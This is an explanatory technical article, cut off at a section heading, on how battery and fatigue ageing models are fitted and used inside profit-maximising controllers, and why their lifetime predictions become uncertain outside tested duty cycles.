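# Lifetime predictions under optimizing controllers: ageing models used outside their test data

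## What does an ageing model do inside a controller?

Batteries, wind turbines and engines wear out at a rate that depends on how people use them. An ageing model is a formula or computer simulation that takes a record of use and predicts the resulting loss of capacity, strength or remaining life. Engineers fit such models to tests that last months or a few years, then use them to predict wear over much longer periods.

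Ageing models are also used in optimizing controllers, software that chooses how a device runs so as to maximise an objective, usually money. If the objective contains only today's income, the controller will tend to run the device hard, so engineers add an ageing model and count the predicted wear as a cost. The model's output then influences the pattern of use whose effects it has to predict.

Grid batteries are a good example of this arrangement, and there are more of them every month. American operators had nearly 52 gigawatts of battery storage by June 2026, according to *Battery storage capacity averaged 70% growth over the last three years* (2026) from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. Operators told the EIA that the main use for 41% of the capacity in 2024 was arbitrage, which means buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive.

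### One battery, one day

The example below uses a battery that stores 5 megawatt-hours (MWh) and charges or discharges at up to 5 megawatts (MW). Xia, Schiele and colleagues (2026) simulated a battery of this size in the British market in *Lifetime Profit-Maximising Co-optimisation of Multi-Service Stacking for Battery Storage*. The day in the example is invented, but its pattern of charging at midday and discharging in the evening is common in sunny places. In October 2025, California's batteries drew 7 gigawatts on average at their midday peak and delivered 7.4 gigawatts at their evening peak (Modo Energy, 2025).

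At eleven in the morning the battery is 10% full, which is called its state of charge. It charges at 2 MW for two hours, which adds 4 MWh (ignoring losses) and brings the state of charge to 90%. It stays there until six in the evening, then discharges at 4 MW for one hour to sell the energy. This brings it back to 10%, where it stays until the next morning.

To compare batteries of different sizes, engineers use the C-rate, which is the current relative to capacity. A rate of 1C fills or empties a battery in one hour. Here the battery charges at 0.4C and discharges at 0.8C. The depth of discharge, the share of the capacity that one cycle uses, is 80%. Equivalent full cycles measure the total charge that passes through the battery, in units of one complete charge and discharge. *Depreciation Cost is a Poor Proxy for Revenue Lost to Aging* (Kumtepeli, Hesse and colleagues, 2024) calculates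 them by adding the energy charged and discharged, then dividing by twice the capacity. The invented day comes to (4 + 4)/(2 × 5) = 0.8 equivalent full cycles.

A battery's duty cycle is its whole pattern of load, rest and temperature over time, and very different duty cycles can produce the same 0.8 equivalent full cycles. For example, grid operators pay for batteries to keep the frequency of the alternating current steady. That job takes short bursts of power every few seconds, so the battery goes through many shallow cycles instead of one deep one. Cutting energy costs at peak times takes deeper cycles. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory simulated both jobs and found that the deeper cycles wore the battery down faster and that the two jobs drove different degradation pathways inside the cells, according to AZoM's *Oak Ridge Physics Framework Simulates Megawatt Battery Aging Processes*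 (2026). A count of equivalent full cycles is therefore not enough to tell how much wear a day has caused.

Cycle ageing is the wear caused by charging and discharging. It depends on the C-rate, the depth of discharge, the temperature and the number of cycles, among other things. Calendar ageing is the loss that occurs over time, even when the battery is at rest, and it depends mainly on temperature and state of charge. Long periods at a high state of charge speed it up, so the five hours that the battery spends at 90% also age it. A controller with an ageing model might charge later in the afternoon, if prices are low enough then.

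A worn battery still works but holds less energy. By convention, it reaches its end of life at 80% of its initial capacity, which is 4 MWh in this case. Xia and colleagues trace the 80% figure to manufacturers' warranties and to the "knee", a point beyond which capacity often falls faster. *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (Umenberger and Rasmussen, 2026) gives a usual range of 65% to 80%, and some researchers use 90%. Because thresholds vary, a lifetime in years is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

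Predicted battery life can depend heavily on how often the battery is cycled. *Aging-Aware Battery Control via Convex Optimization* (Nnorom, Ogut and colleagues, 2025) uses a published ageing model to calculate the life of a 4.125 MWh battery that fully charges and discharges in each cycle, with end of life set at 90% of original capacity. The battery lasts 5.6 years at two cycles a day and 2.75 years at four, or roughly 4,000 cycles in both cases. Under this model, and for this kind of use, the battery lasts for a nearly fixed number of cycles, so the controller's task is to use them in the hours that earn the most.

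### Limits and wear

A battery's voltage, current and temperature have to stay within bounds at every instant, because outside them the cells can overheat or suffer immediate damage. In *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Degradation-aware Market Participation of Battery Energy Storage Systems*, for example, Holtorf and Shin (2026) keep the voltage of each simulated cell between 2.4 and 3.65 volts, the current within 10C in either direction, and the state of charge between 30% and 90%. Sensors read voltage, current and temperature continually, so the operator finds out immediately if a plan breaks a limit on any of these, and protective circuits can disconnect the battery.

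Battery wear accumulates too slowly to show up in one day's measurements. When Xia and colleagues had their controller ignore ageing, the simulated battery lost 20% of its capacity in 13.8 years, or about 0.004 of a percentage point a day (200 watt-hours out of five million). It takes months for the loss to stand out from measurement error, and by then a controller that trades every half hour has made thousands of decisions. A capacity test at that point measures only their combined effect, so it cannot show which decisions did the damage.

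A controller can obey every instantaneous limit and still wear the battery out early. Xia and colleagues compared strategies that all obeyed the same basic limits on power and stored energy. Under the strategy that ignored ageing, the battery reached 80% after 13.8 years. Under the most profitable one, which counted both calendar and cycle ageing as costs, it took 18.7 years.

### The price of wear

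The usual way to make a controller take account of wear is to subtract it from the revenue. Over each planning period the controller chooses the charging and discharging that maximise

$$\sum_t p_t\, b_t\, \Delta t \;-\; c\, Q_{\text{loss}}$$

Here $t$ indexes the time steps of the plan (half hours, say), $p_t$ is the price of electricity in that step, $b_t$ is the power that the battery delivers (negative when it charges), and $\Delta t$ is the length of the step. The sum is the revenue from trading. $Q_{\text{loss}}$ is the capacity loss that the ageing model predicts for the plan, with calendar and cycle ageing added together. The factor $c$ is the price of wear, in money per percentage point of capacity. The instantaneous limits are separate constraints that every plan must satisfy.

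The simplest way to set $c$ is from the cost of replacement. In an example from Kumtepeli and colleagues, a battery costs $1,000 and retires after losing 20% of its capacity, so each percentage point costs $50. If the 5 MWh battery costs an illustrative £1 million, a point costs £50,000, and an evening sale that adds 0.003 of a point of wear has to earn more than £150. Only the added wear counts, because calendar ageing continues even when the battery is idle. If the true figure is 0.006, a sale that earns £200 still goes ahead but loses £100, and the operator's screen doesn't show the loss.

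Even with a perfect ageing model, the replacement cost can be a poor guide to the price of wear, $c$. Kumtepeli and colleagues removed modelling error by giving the controller the same ageing equations that drove their simulation, and then varied $c$. Without interest, lifetime revenue peaked when $c$ was about six times the replacement-based price; at 5% interest, the best value was about three times that price. These values are higher because lost capacity reduces future trading revenue, and this simulated battery earned about six times its cost over its life. A mismatch between $c$ and the revenue lost later can cut profit by 30% to 50% compared with the best case.

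$c$ should therefore represent an opportunity cost, the future revenue lost to today's wear, which nobody knows in advance. According to Umenberger and Rasmussen, most researchers either use the replacement cost or something similar, or run a parameter sweep, simulating the battery's whole life at many values of $c$ and keeping the best. A sweep needs many years of future electricity prices. Nnorom and colleagues repeated the 2012 Texas prices instead, and got lifetimes between 6 and 22 years depending on $c$.

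A controller can also estimate the lost revenue from experience. Kumtepeli and colleagues averaged the revenue per unit of wear over the past year and updated $c$ as they went. This earned €1,528.9 per kilowatt-hour of capacity, compared with €1,529.3 for the best fixed price in their sweep. They say the method works only if recent revenue resembles future revenue and ageing is slow and smooth. Umenberger and Rasmussen then built a simple artificial case where it does badly. The average settles at around 0.41 when the right price is about 0.87, so the battery wears out too soon and collects a total reward of 140 out of a possible 174. Their own method, which divides total revenue by total wear and corrects for how fast the battery is ageing, collects 171.

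The sweep and the running average both rely on the ageing model a second time, because it also predicts the wear that goes into them. If the model is wrong about some pattern of use, $Q_{\text{loss}}$ will be wrong, and the price that multiplies it may be wrong too.

### Planning and learning

Model predictive control replans repeatedly. The controller starts from the battery's present state, uses a model to compute the best plan for a short period ahead, carries out only the first part, then takes new readings and begins again. Xia and colleagues' controller plans two days ahead and carries out the first day. Its readings of state of charge and remaining capacity come from SimSES, an open-source battery simulator.

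With the most detailed ageing cost, lifetime revenue rose from £4.02 million to £5.32 million. Simpler, linear versions of the same ageing law kept the battery above 80% for all 20 simulated years, but it earned at most £4.92 million because the penalty on wear kept it out of profitable trades. Small changes in how a controller represents ageing can evidently change the schedule a good deal. However, the ageing cost in the controller and the ageing in SimSES are versions of one semi-empirical model (equations of a form suggested by physics, with coefficients fitted to test data) for one type of commercial cell. The simulated lifetime of 18.7 years therefore shows that the controller works well if this model is right, but it is not evidence that a real battery would last that long on the same schedule.

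Reinforcement learning works without an explicit plan. An algorithm tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and adjusts a policy, a rule that turns what the controller observes into what it does, so that the total reward grows. This takes a huge number of attempts, many of them bad, so for batteries it happens mostly in simulation. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* (2025), a typical case, the policy learned on four parallel simulations, each of which tracked the charge, temperature and health of a 21 kilowatt-hour battery pack. The reward combined the trading result with a degradation cost based on an assumed replacement cost of €3,000. In *Gym4ReaL*, a public collection of test problems, Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues (2025) offer a similar task and caution that strong performance in these tests does not guarantee the same in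 real deployments.

Holtorf and Shin point out that trading earns money within minutes or hours, while the cost of degradation appears over years. A two-day plan stops long before the battery's end of life, and a learning algorithm would need an extremely large amount of computation to simulate years of operation in fine time steps and connect an action with its consequences. Holtorf and Shin instead work backwards from the end of life to calculate beforehand what a battery at each level of health can still earn. Their controller then weighs that value against immediate revenue at each time step. This approach earned at least 10% more than the alternatives they tested on historical market data. But it still relies on a model to predict the decline in health, in this case a physics-based model that simulates the growth of a film on the negative electrode.

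In all these designs, the controller uses the ageing model in place of a measurement that would arrive too late to be useful. How well this works depends on the model's tested domain, which is the set of duty cycles in the data that engineers used to fit or check it. Nnorom and colleagues note that models that simply follow observed data can fail outside their test conditions. The objective above does not keep the controller inside the tested domain. The controller picks the highest-scoring schedule that satisfies the instantaneous limits, and a schedule can score highly because the model underestimates its wear. The controller may therefore choose a duty cycle that no laboratory has run, and it is unclear how far the predicted lifetime can be trusted for such a cycle.

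## How are ageing models fitted, and what do the tests cover?

Most ageing models in controllers are short formulas, because a controller has to evaluate the model repeatedly as it plans. Engineers keep cells under constant conditions for months, fit a curve to each cell's capacity over time, and then fit further formulas for how that curve changes with temperature, state of charge and other conditions. Gasper and Smith (2021) describe this procedure in *Predictive battery lifetime modeling at NREL*, a talk from an American national laboratory. The result is one equation for all the cells, which returns a number for any conditions a controller enters, including conditions nobody tested.

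### A battery at rest

Calendar ageing is the easier part to model, because a single process causes most of it. In a cell with a graphite negative electrode, the electrolyte reacts with lithium at the surface of the graphite and forms a film, the solid-electrolyte interphase. Lithium in the film can no longer store energy, so the cell loses capacity. As the film thickens, the reacting substances take longer to diffuse through it, and growth slows down. If the growth rate is inversely proportional to the thickness $x$, then

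$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{a}{x} \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \sqrt{2at}$$

where $a$ is a constant. The thickness, and with it the lost capacity, grows with the square root of time.

Schimpe, von Kuepach and colleagues (2018) used this law in *Comprehensive Modeling of Temperature-Dependent Degradation Mechanisms in Lithium Iron Phosphate Batteries*. They studied a commercial cell designed for stationary storage and wrote its calendar loss as

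$$Q_{\text{cal}} = k(T, s)\,\sqrt{t}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, $s$ is the state of charge and $k$ is a rate that comes from fitting. At 25 °C and 50% charge they found $k = 3.694 \times 10^{-4}$ per square root of an hour. That works out at a loss of about 3.5% in the first year and 6.9% after four years, since four times the time only doubles the loss.

For temperature they used the Arrhenius equation, the standard description of how chemical reactions speed up with heat:

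$$k(T) = k_{\text{ref}} \exp\left[-\frac{E_a}{R}\left(\frac{1}{T} - \frac{1}{T_{\text{ref}}}\right)\right]$$

Temperatures are in kelvin, $R$ is the gas constant, and the activation energy $E_a$ sets how sensitive the reaction is to temperature. The fit gave an $E_a$ of 20,592 joules per mole, which makes $k$ about 1.7 times as high at 45 °C as at 25 °C. Because loss grows with the square root of time, the warmer cell reaches any given loss in about 35% of the time the cooler one takes.

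State of charge matters because it changes the electrical potential of the negative electrode, which drives the film-forming reaction. The Tafel equation relates the speed of such a reaction to the potential, and Schimpe and colleagues adapted it to

$$k(s) = k_{\text{ref}}\left(\exp\left[\frac{\alpha F}{R\,T_{\text{ref}}}\,\bigl(U_{\text{ref}} - U(s)\bigr)\right] + k_0\right)$$

Here $U(s)$ is the electrode's potential at state of charge $s$, $U_{\text{ref}}$ is its value at 50%, $F$ is the Faraday constant, and $\alpha$ and $k_0$ are fitted numbers (0.384 and 0.142). The constant $k_0$ isn't part of the Tafel equation. The researchers added it because the fit was poor without it, and they say it needs further investigation. Such additions are common in semi-empirical models.

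The potential of graphite falls in steps as the cell charges, so the ageing rate has plateaus. With the fitted values, lowering a resting battery from 100% to 90% slows calendar ageing by only about 2%, while lowering it from 90% to 60% slows it by about a third. A controller that uses this model to limit ageing therefore gains almost nothing by resting the battery at 90% instead of 100%, but benefits substantially from going well below 90%.

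The full rate multiplies the temperature factor by the state-of-charge factor, which is correct only if the two effects are independent.

### Adding the wear from cycling

Engineers usually add a second loss for charging and discharging. Naumann and colleagues fitted the following form to another long study of the same type of cell, and Gasper, Collath and colleagues (2022) re-examined it in *Machine-Learning Assisted Identification of Accurate Battery Lifetime Models with Uncertainty*:

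$$Q_{\text{cyc}} = (\gamma_1 r + \gamma_2)\,\bigl(\gamma_3 (D - 0.6)^3 + \gamma_4\bigr)\,\sqrt{n}$$

In this equation, $r$ is the C-rate, $D$ is the depth of discharge as a fraction, $n$ is the number of equivalent full cycles, and the $\gamma$s are fitted coefficients. The total loss is $Q_{\text{cal}} + Q_{\text{cyc}}$.

This term has much less basis in physics. No theory of electrodes leads to a cubic curve centred on 60% depth; the curve just fits the data closely. Gasper and colleagues reviewed about twenty published formulas for the rate of cycle ageing and found little agreement on their form or even on which variables to include, although most of the studies used similar chemistries. Depth and temperature appear most often. Many formulas omit state of charge, perhaps because researchers had too few cells to test it.

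Cycling tests also mix calendar and cycle ageing, because a cell grows older while it cycles. In Naumann and colleagues' data, cells that cycled faster lost more capacity per day, but slower cells lost more per equivalent full cycle because each cycle took far longer. Naumann and colleagues had to subtract the predicted calendar loss to find that a higher C-rate does more damage per cycle. Any error in the calendar term therefore carries over into the cycle term.

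In the same cells, cycling at about 20% depth around half charge caused a quick loss of capacity that levelled off within 300 days. Deeper and shallower cycles both caused less of this loss. The formula above leaves out this break-in loss, so Gasper and colleagues added a third term for it and used a search algorithm to help choose new formulas for the other two terms. The average error on the constant-condition tests fell to 0.79% of capacity, from 1.66% for the older model refitted to the same data.

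They then left the new term out of their simulations of real use because they assumed that break-in occurs only above two equivalent full cycles a day. The loss comes from lithium spreading unevenly through the cell, and rest gives the lithium time to even out. The assumption is plausible, but the threshold is their own judgement, and a controller would exceed it if trading at three cycles a day were profitable.

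### From constant tests to a changing duty cycle

Each formula so far gives the loss after a time $t$ under constant conditions. In service, a battery's temperature and charge vary, so the controller needs the loss over the next hour, given the existing wear.

Take a general law $Q = k\,t^z$, where $z$ is the exponent (0.5 for the square root). Its derivative gives the rate of loss:

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = z\,k\,t^{\,z-1}$$

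The difficulty is that $t$ here means time since new under today's conditions, and the battery has spent its life under many others. Gasper and colleagues describe the usual solution, which replaces $t$ with a "virtual time" $t^*$, the time that a new battery would have needed under today's conditions to reach the present loss:

$$t^* = \left(\frac{Q}{k}\right)^{1/z}, \qquad \Delta Q = k\,(t^* + \Delta t)^z - Q$$

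At each step, the software calculates $k$ for the present conditions, finds $t^*$ and adds $\Delta Q$ to the loss. It calculates cycle ageing the same way, using equivalent full cycles instead of time.

Suppose a battery at half charge spends one year at 25 °C and the next at 45 °C. With Schimpe and colleagues' numbers, it loses 3.5% in the first year. A new battery at 45 °C would lose that much in 0.35 years, so the second year runs from 0.35 to 1.35 years on the 45 °C curve and brings the total loss to 6.8%. If the hot year comes first, the battery loses 5.8% and then 1.0%, for the same total.

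The order makes no difference because the method assumes path independence, meaning that the rate of ageing depends only on the battery's current wear and the present conditions. Gasper and colleagues acknowledge that in some experiments the order of cycles, or the number of cycles between rests, did affect the damage, and they describe accurate prediction in such cases as an open problem.

Eliminating $t$ from the square-root law gives $dQ/dt = k^2/(2Q)$, so the predicted wear from an identical day shrinks as the battery ages. An optimizing controller is therefore penalized less for treating an old battery harshly than for treating a new one the same way. Real cells may reach the knee late in life, but Schimpe and colleagues saw none above 80% capacity. They state that their model does not include the knee and cannot predict it.

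Depth of discharge is harder to handle than temperature because it has no value at a single instant, so the software first has to divide the record into cycles. Rainflow counting, a common method, pairs up the turning points and treats a small reversal inside a larger swing as a separate cycle. If the state of charge goes from 10% to 90%, down to 70%, up to 85% and then down to 10%, rainflow counting finds one cycle of 80% depth and one of 15%. SimSES, the simulator that Xia and colleagues used, uses a simpler method. It calculates ageing once a day and adds cycle ageing only when at least half an equivalent full cycle has passed through the battery.

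To test their model, Schimpe and colleagues ran cells on a current profile from a home with solar panels for up to 348 days. At the end of the tests, the model's error was no more than 1% of the original capacity. As a share of the capacity lost, the error reached 21%. Gasper and colleagues checked their models against 13 groups of cells whose conditions changed during the test. The average error was 0.68% of capacity for their new model and 0.84% for the refitted older one, though the older one did better on cells that were only in storage.

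Both models look accurate on these tests, but their worst-case lifetime predictions differ widely. Gasper and colleagues simulated three uses: frequency control, cutting peaks in an industrial site's demand, and storing a household's solar power. They took the pessimistic end of a 99% confidence interval as the worst case. In that case, the older model predicted that the battery would fall to 80% capacity after 7 to 10 years, depending on the use, while the new one predicted at least 15 years for all three. The best estimates from both models were close, at 15 years or more, because calendar ageing dominated. Gasper and colleagues expect larger differences between the models for a battery that is used more heavily.

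### Metal and composite parts

Wind turbine blades, shafts and welded frames wear out mainly by fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loads. The counterpart of the battery formulas is the stress-life curve:

$$N = C\,S^{-m}$$

Here $S$ is the size of the stress cycle, $N$ is the number of such cycles until failure, and $C$ and $m$ are constants for the material and the type of part. Engineers find $C$ and $m$ by loading many samples at constant amplitude until they break. The exponent $m$ is around 3 for welded steel and around 10 for the glass-fibre composites in turbine blades.

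A part in service sees cycles of many sizes. Rainflow counting comes from this field, and it sorts the load record into $n_1$ cycles of size $S_1$, $n_2$ cycles of size $S_2$ and so on. Miner's sum then adds the share of life that each group uses up:

$$D = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N_i}$$

with failure expected when the sum $D$ reaches 1. For example, suppose a welded part survives one million cycles at 100 megapascals. With $m = 3$ it survives eight million at 50. If each year brings 50,000 of the large cycles and 400,000 of the small ones, each group uses up 5% of the life and the part lasts 10 years. With $m = 10$ the same small cycles use up only 0.04% a year, and the part lasts almost 20 years. For a composite blade, nearly all the predicted damage therefore comes from the largest loads, which are often the rarest and the hardest to estimate.

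The exponent also magnifies errors in the loads. If the true loads are 10% higher than the model's, the predicted life is too long by a factor of $1.1^3 = 1.33$ at $m = 3$ and $1.1^{10} = 2.59$ at $m = 10$. At $m = 10$, a blade with a calculated life of 25 years would last less than 10 years. Controllers affect these loads directly because they set the blade angles and the generator's torque.

Miner's sum is the same for any order of the loads, so it relies on the same kind of assumption as the virtual time in battery models. It is also linear, so each cycle of a given size does the same damage on the first day as on the last.

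Engineers use similar laws for other equipment. For the paper insulation in transformers, they use an Arrhenius-type law, and a rule of thumb is that life halves for every 6 to 8 °C rise in temperature. In power semiconductors, which switch the current in inverters, the number of temperature cycles to failure falls as a power of the temperature swing, and the law usually includes an Arrhenius factor for the average temperature.

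### What happens over twenty years

A long forecast depends heavily on the exponent of time. If a cell loses 2% of its capacity in eight months of storage, a law with exponent $z$ predicts a loss of $2 \times 30^z$ percent after twenty years, which is 30 times as long.

| Exponent | Loss at 8 months | Loss at 16 months | Loss at 20 years | Time to lose 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2% | 2.7% | 9% | 111 years |
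| 0.5 | 2% | 2.8% | 11% | 67 years |
| 0.75 | 2% | 3.4% | 26% | 14 years |

Published models of lithium-ion cells have used all three values, or values close to them. Even in a test twice as long, the first two rows would differ by only 0.1 percentage points, while Schimpe and colleagues report differences of up to 1% of capacity between cells under identical conditions.

The square root of time is the usual choice, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. In *Revisiting the t0.5 Dependence of SEI Growth*, Attia, Chueh and Harris (2020) fitted power laws with a free exponent to 17 series of measurements from six published datasets and one of their own. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent contained 0.5 in only one of the 17. The exponents for commercial cells in storage were close to 0.5, between 0.48 and 0.61. Most of the series from cycling cells gave lower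 exponents, including 0.35 to 0.43 for one set of cells that cycled slowly for almost eleven years.

Researchers had often justified the square root by citing a high R², a common measure of how closely a curve follows the data. Attia and colleagues show that this is weak evidence. They fitted a square root plus a constant to noise-free points generated from $5x^{0.3}$. R² was above 0.99, even though the fitted curve rises further above the true one as $x$ grows.

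Two papers support the physics behind the square-root law. *A four parameter model for the solid-electrolyte interphase to predict battery aging* (2021) derives the law for storage and reports excellent agreement with measured capacity. *Growth of the Solid-Electrolyte Interphase* (2022), a direct reply to Attia and colleagues, argues that the growing film uses up charge, so a cell in storage slowly drifts to a lower state of charge, where the film grows more slowly. An exponent below 0.5 can therefore appear even if diffusion limits the growth rate. If this is right, the low exponent is partly a result of the test procedure and may not apply to a battery that a controller keeps recharging.

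In *Challenging Practices of Algebraic Battery Life Models through Statistical Validation*, Gasper, Gering and colleagues (2021) examined how such differences affect a long forecast. They used Schimpe and colleagues' storage data on 22 lithium iron phosphate cells, kept for about eight months at 10 °C to 55 °C and at charge levels from empty to full. The data included an average of ten or eleven capacity measurements per cell. The researchers fitted their models to 16 cells and tested them on the other six. They compared four kinds of curve (square root, free power law, stretched exponential and S-shaped sigmoid) and used an algorithm to search more than a million candidate formulas describing the effects of temperature and charge level.

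The square-root model that Schimpe and colleagues had designed for these cells missed the measured capacity by about 0.25 of a percentage point on average. The best model, the sigmoid, missed by about 0.125. Gasper and colleagues then used both to predict capacity over 20 years at 50% charge. At 10 °C, the square-root model predicted a 5% loss within four years, while the sigmoid predicted the same loss after almost eleven. They conclude that square-root models may overpredict the loss by almost 100% at long times. The forecasts differed by up to 10 percentage points of capacity, which is half of what a battery loses before it retires at 80%.

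Nobody has stored these cells for 20 years, so "overpredict" here means relative to models that fit the eight months of data better. The case for those models is still fairly strong. When Gasper and colleagues fitted one free exponent to all the cells, the estimate was near 0.45, and 0.5 stayed outside the 90% confidence interval however much of the data they used. No single exponent suited every cell. Cells at high charge and 10 °C to 25 °C had values between 0.35 and 0.4, while empty cells lost capacity at an almost constant rate. With an exponent of 0.35, the 2% loss in the table would grow to 6.6% in 20 years, compared with 11% under the square-root model.

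If the model overestimates calendar ageing, the battery outlasts its forecast, but the controller will turn down profitable trades to keep the state of charge low. It may also cycle the battery too hard if the model predicts that most of the capacity will be lost with time anyway.

Gasper and colleagues also tested extrapolation to new conditions by removing all the cells at 25% charge or less, refitting the models and predicting the removed cells. The sigmoid that used the electrode potential had an average error of 0.13% on the remaining cells and 3.25% on the removed ones. A second version, which used the state of charge directly, had errors of 0.17% and 0.14%. When they removed the fastest-ageing cells instead, the version with the potential did better, at 0.19% against 0.34%.

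The potential is the more physical of the two inputs, but it rises steeply as a cell approaches empty, and the reduced data contained nothing from that region. Someone with only the remaining cells could not have detected the failure from the quality of the fit. They would have picked the model with the lower error, which was wrong for a nearly empty battery.

### What the test campaigns cover

Gasper and Smith say a typical laboratory study tests 10 to 100 cells under pre-defined loads for one or two years, while real batteries face varying loads for 10 to 20 years or more. *Comprehensive battery aging dataset* (Luh and Blank, 2024) compares nine of the largest public datasets, which cover 31 to 258 cells each.

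Their own dataset covers 228 cells of a type typical of electric cars, tested under 76 sets of conditions, with results for the first 449 days. Sixteen sets cover storage, 48 cover constant cycling and 12 follow driving profiles. The tests use four temperatures, from 0 °C to 40 °C. The constant cycling tests combine these with four pairs of charging and discharging rates and three ranges of charge (0–100%, 10–100% and 10–90%), so every cell in them has a depth of discharge of at least about 80%. The cells also rest for only five minutes between charging and discharging. These choices make sense for a study of car batteries and fast charging, but the data provide little evidence about how a grid battery ages when it makes shallow cycles and then waits for hours.

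The data behind the 2022 model of Gasper and colleagues span about 900 days and cover cycle depths from 1% to 100%, but they cover other conditions less well. Of the 19 groups of cells in constant cycling, 16 ran at 40 °C and three at 25 °C. This was too little variation to fit an effect of temperature on cycle ageing, so the model doesn't include one. The average state of charge varied only in cycles of 20% depth. Only one group combined deep cycles with a high C-rate, and the model's predictions were most uncertain under those conditions.

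On an ordinary day, the 5 MWh battery from the earlier example cycles once between 10% and 90%. One of the 19 groups of test cells cycled over the same range at a similar rate (0.5C), but at 40 °C and without long rests, so it completed about seven cycles a day. A different group sat at 87.5% charge, also at 40 °C. The model adds the wear from the two kinds of test and uses the calendar formula to adjust for a cooler battery. One of the profiles used to check the model, from a home with solar panels, is closer to the battery's daily use, though it had lower currents and was also run at 40 °C.

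Ageing tests have to run fast for their results to arrive in time to be useful. According to Gasper and colleagues, a cell can complete 10,000 cycles in two years in the laboratory, but might take more than 20 years in real use. Damage that needs calendar time to develop may not appear in the fast test, and the test's harsh conditions can cause damage that may never appear in service.

Testing more cells would help, but it can't cover every combination of operating conditions. Suppose a laboratory varies six conditions: temperature, average state of charge, depth of discharge, charging rate, discharging rate and length of rest. At five levels each, there are $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations, which would require 46,875 cells at three per combination. A study with 76 sets of conditions, like Luh and Blank's, could cover at most 0.5% of that grid. Even the full grid would include only tests that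 repeat the same cycle throughout, while a controller that follows electricity prices can change all six conditions from one day to the next.

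## Why does a fitted ageing law fail under a new pattern of use?

Several kinds of damage develop in a battery cell at once, and each depends on use in its own way. A fitted ageing law describes their combined effect in one set of tests. When the pattern of use changes, the mixture of damage can change too, and the old coefficients no longer apply. This makes extrapolation riskier for batteries, although fitted laws can still give good answers for untested conditions. For example, chemists often apply the Arrhenius equation beyond the temperatures at which they measured a reaction, and this works as long as the same reaction determines the rate.

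### When another mechanism takes over

The film on the graphite grows fastest when the cell is warm and full, whereas lithium plating occurs mainly in the cold and at high charging currents. If lithium ions reach the graphite during charging faster than it can take them in, some settle on its surface as metal. Part of this metal dissolves again during the next discharge, a process called stripping, but the rest no longer stores energy.

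Particles in the electrodes can also crack because they swell and shrink as lithium enters and leaves. High currents add to the stress by making lithium spread unevenly through each particle. Fragments that lose electrical contact stop storing lithium, and new film grows on the surfaces the cracks expose.

These differences matter even for temperature. With Schimpe and colleagues' values, the Arrhenius equation gives a calendar rate $k$ at 0 °C that is a little under half its value at 25 °C, so a controller using only this formula would favour running the battery hard when it is cold. Film growth does slow down in the cold. But when Waldmann and colleagues cycled cells below 25 °C, the cells aged faster as the temperature fell, and dissection pointed to lithium plating. Attia, Bills and colleagues (2022) describe the experiment in *"Knees" in lithium-ion battery aging trajectories*, a review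 of batteries whose decline suddenly speeds up. An engineer with data only from 25 °C upwards could fit the Arrhenius equation very well and still wrongly predict that cooling the cells to 5 °C would slow their ageing.

Physics-based models have the same problem if they leave out a process or its dependence on temperature. *Physics-based modeling of cyclic and calendar aging of LIBs* (2026) presents a model, calibrated at 20 °C, for cells with silicon and graphite in the negative electrode. The researchers excluded cells cycled at 50 °C or more from their overview of the model's accuracy. They warn that extrapolating to higher temperatures may cause significant errors, partly because heat can trigger effects that the model doesn't include.

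One ageing mechanism can also take over from another late in a battery's life, even if its use doesn't change. This is a common cause of the knee. Attia, Bills and colleagues describe one version in which the damage stays hidden for a long time. A cell's capacity depends on whichever is smaller, the amount of lithium that can still move or the room for it in the negative electrode. Manufacturers usually build that electrode with more room than the cell needs, so the cell can lose some of it without losing capacity.

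Take an invented cell with capacity, in percent of the initial value, after $n$ cycles of

$$Q(n) = \min\left(100 - 0.5\sqrt{n},\;\; 120 - 0.05\,n\right)$$

The first expression is the remaining lithium, which the growing film uses up. The second is the room in the negative electrode, which shrinks steadily as material breaks away. For about 650 cycles the capacity follows a square-root law exactly, and a fit to those measurements predicts that the cell will reach 80% after 1,600 cycles. But at cycle 656 the room in the electrode becomes the limit, the loss per cycle jumps about fivefold, and the cell reaches 80% after 800 cycles.

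Now suppose a controller finds a profitable schedule whose higher currents destroy electrode material twice as fast but use up lithium at the same rate as before. This cell reaches 80% after 400 cycles. However, its capacity matches the other cell's for the first 280 cycles, so the operator can't detect the faster loss of electrode material from capacity tests in that period.

According to Attia, Bills and colleagues, the voltage curve of a very slow charge or discharge can often reveal the loss of electrode material before it affects capacity. Other causes of capacity loss are harder to detect. Some cells with silicon electrodes rely on an electrolyte additive, and their capacity falls quickly once the additive runs out. Cells that started with different amounts of it behaved almost identically until then.

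A knee can also come from damage that reinforces itself. The film on the graphite partly fills the electrode's pores, which slows the ions until lithium starts to plate. The plated metal narrows the pores further, which causes more plating. Simulations by several groups have reproduced knees this way. Experiments have confirmed that pores shrink with use, but not the full sequence.

Medina, Lodge and colleagues (2026) followed one such decline cycle by cycle in *Characterization, ageing and post-mortem dataset of commercial 58Ah prismatic NMC cells*. They charged a cell at 2C, above the manufacturer's limit of 1.2C. After each ordinary charge, they discharged it briefly and looked for a bump in the voltage signal, which is a sign of lithium stripping and therefore of earlier plating. The bump appeared at the start of the test, faded, and returned only after a long period, when the cell suddenly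 failed. The test covered only one cell, and it is unclear whether plating caused the failure, because lithium found after a knee may be a cause or an effect, as Attia, Bills and colleagues point out. Still, a formula fitted to the period without the bump would not have predicted the failure.

In the same study, the researchers kept another cell at 45 °C throughout its life, charged it to 4.45 volts, 0.1 volts above its rated maximum, and held it at that voltage. When they opened the cell, they found cracks in many particles of the positive electrode and a thick crust over the graphite.

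The conditions that cause a knee are hard to predict from other cells. In the studies that Attia, Bills and colleagues collected, some cells developed knees at charging rates between 0.5C and 1C, and others at rates up to 8C. Storage can also cause a knee. When Ecker and colleagues stored cells at 50 °C, those at full charge reached a knee after 100 days, while those at 85% charge or less showed none after 400. Tests only up to 85% would have given no reason to expect the knee at full charge.

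Attia, Bills and colleagues compared 303 cells from 17 datasets, choosing only cells that had a knee, the point where capacity starts to fall faster. In all but one dataset, the knee came by the time capacity had fallen to 80%. We can't tell from this comparison how common knees are, but a cell that has one will usually need replacing earlier than a smooth curve through its first years would suggest.

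### Conditions that change each other's effects

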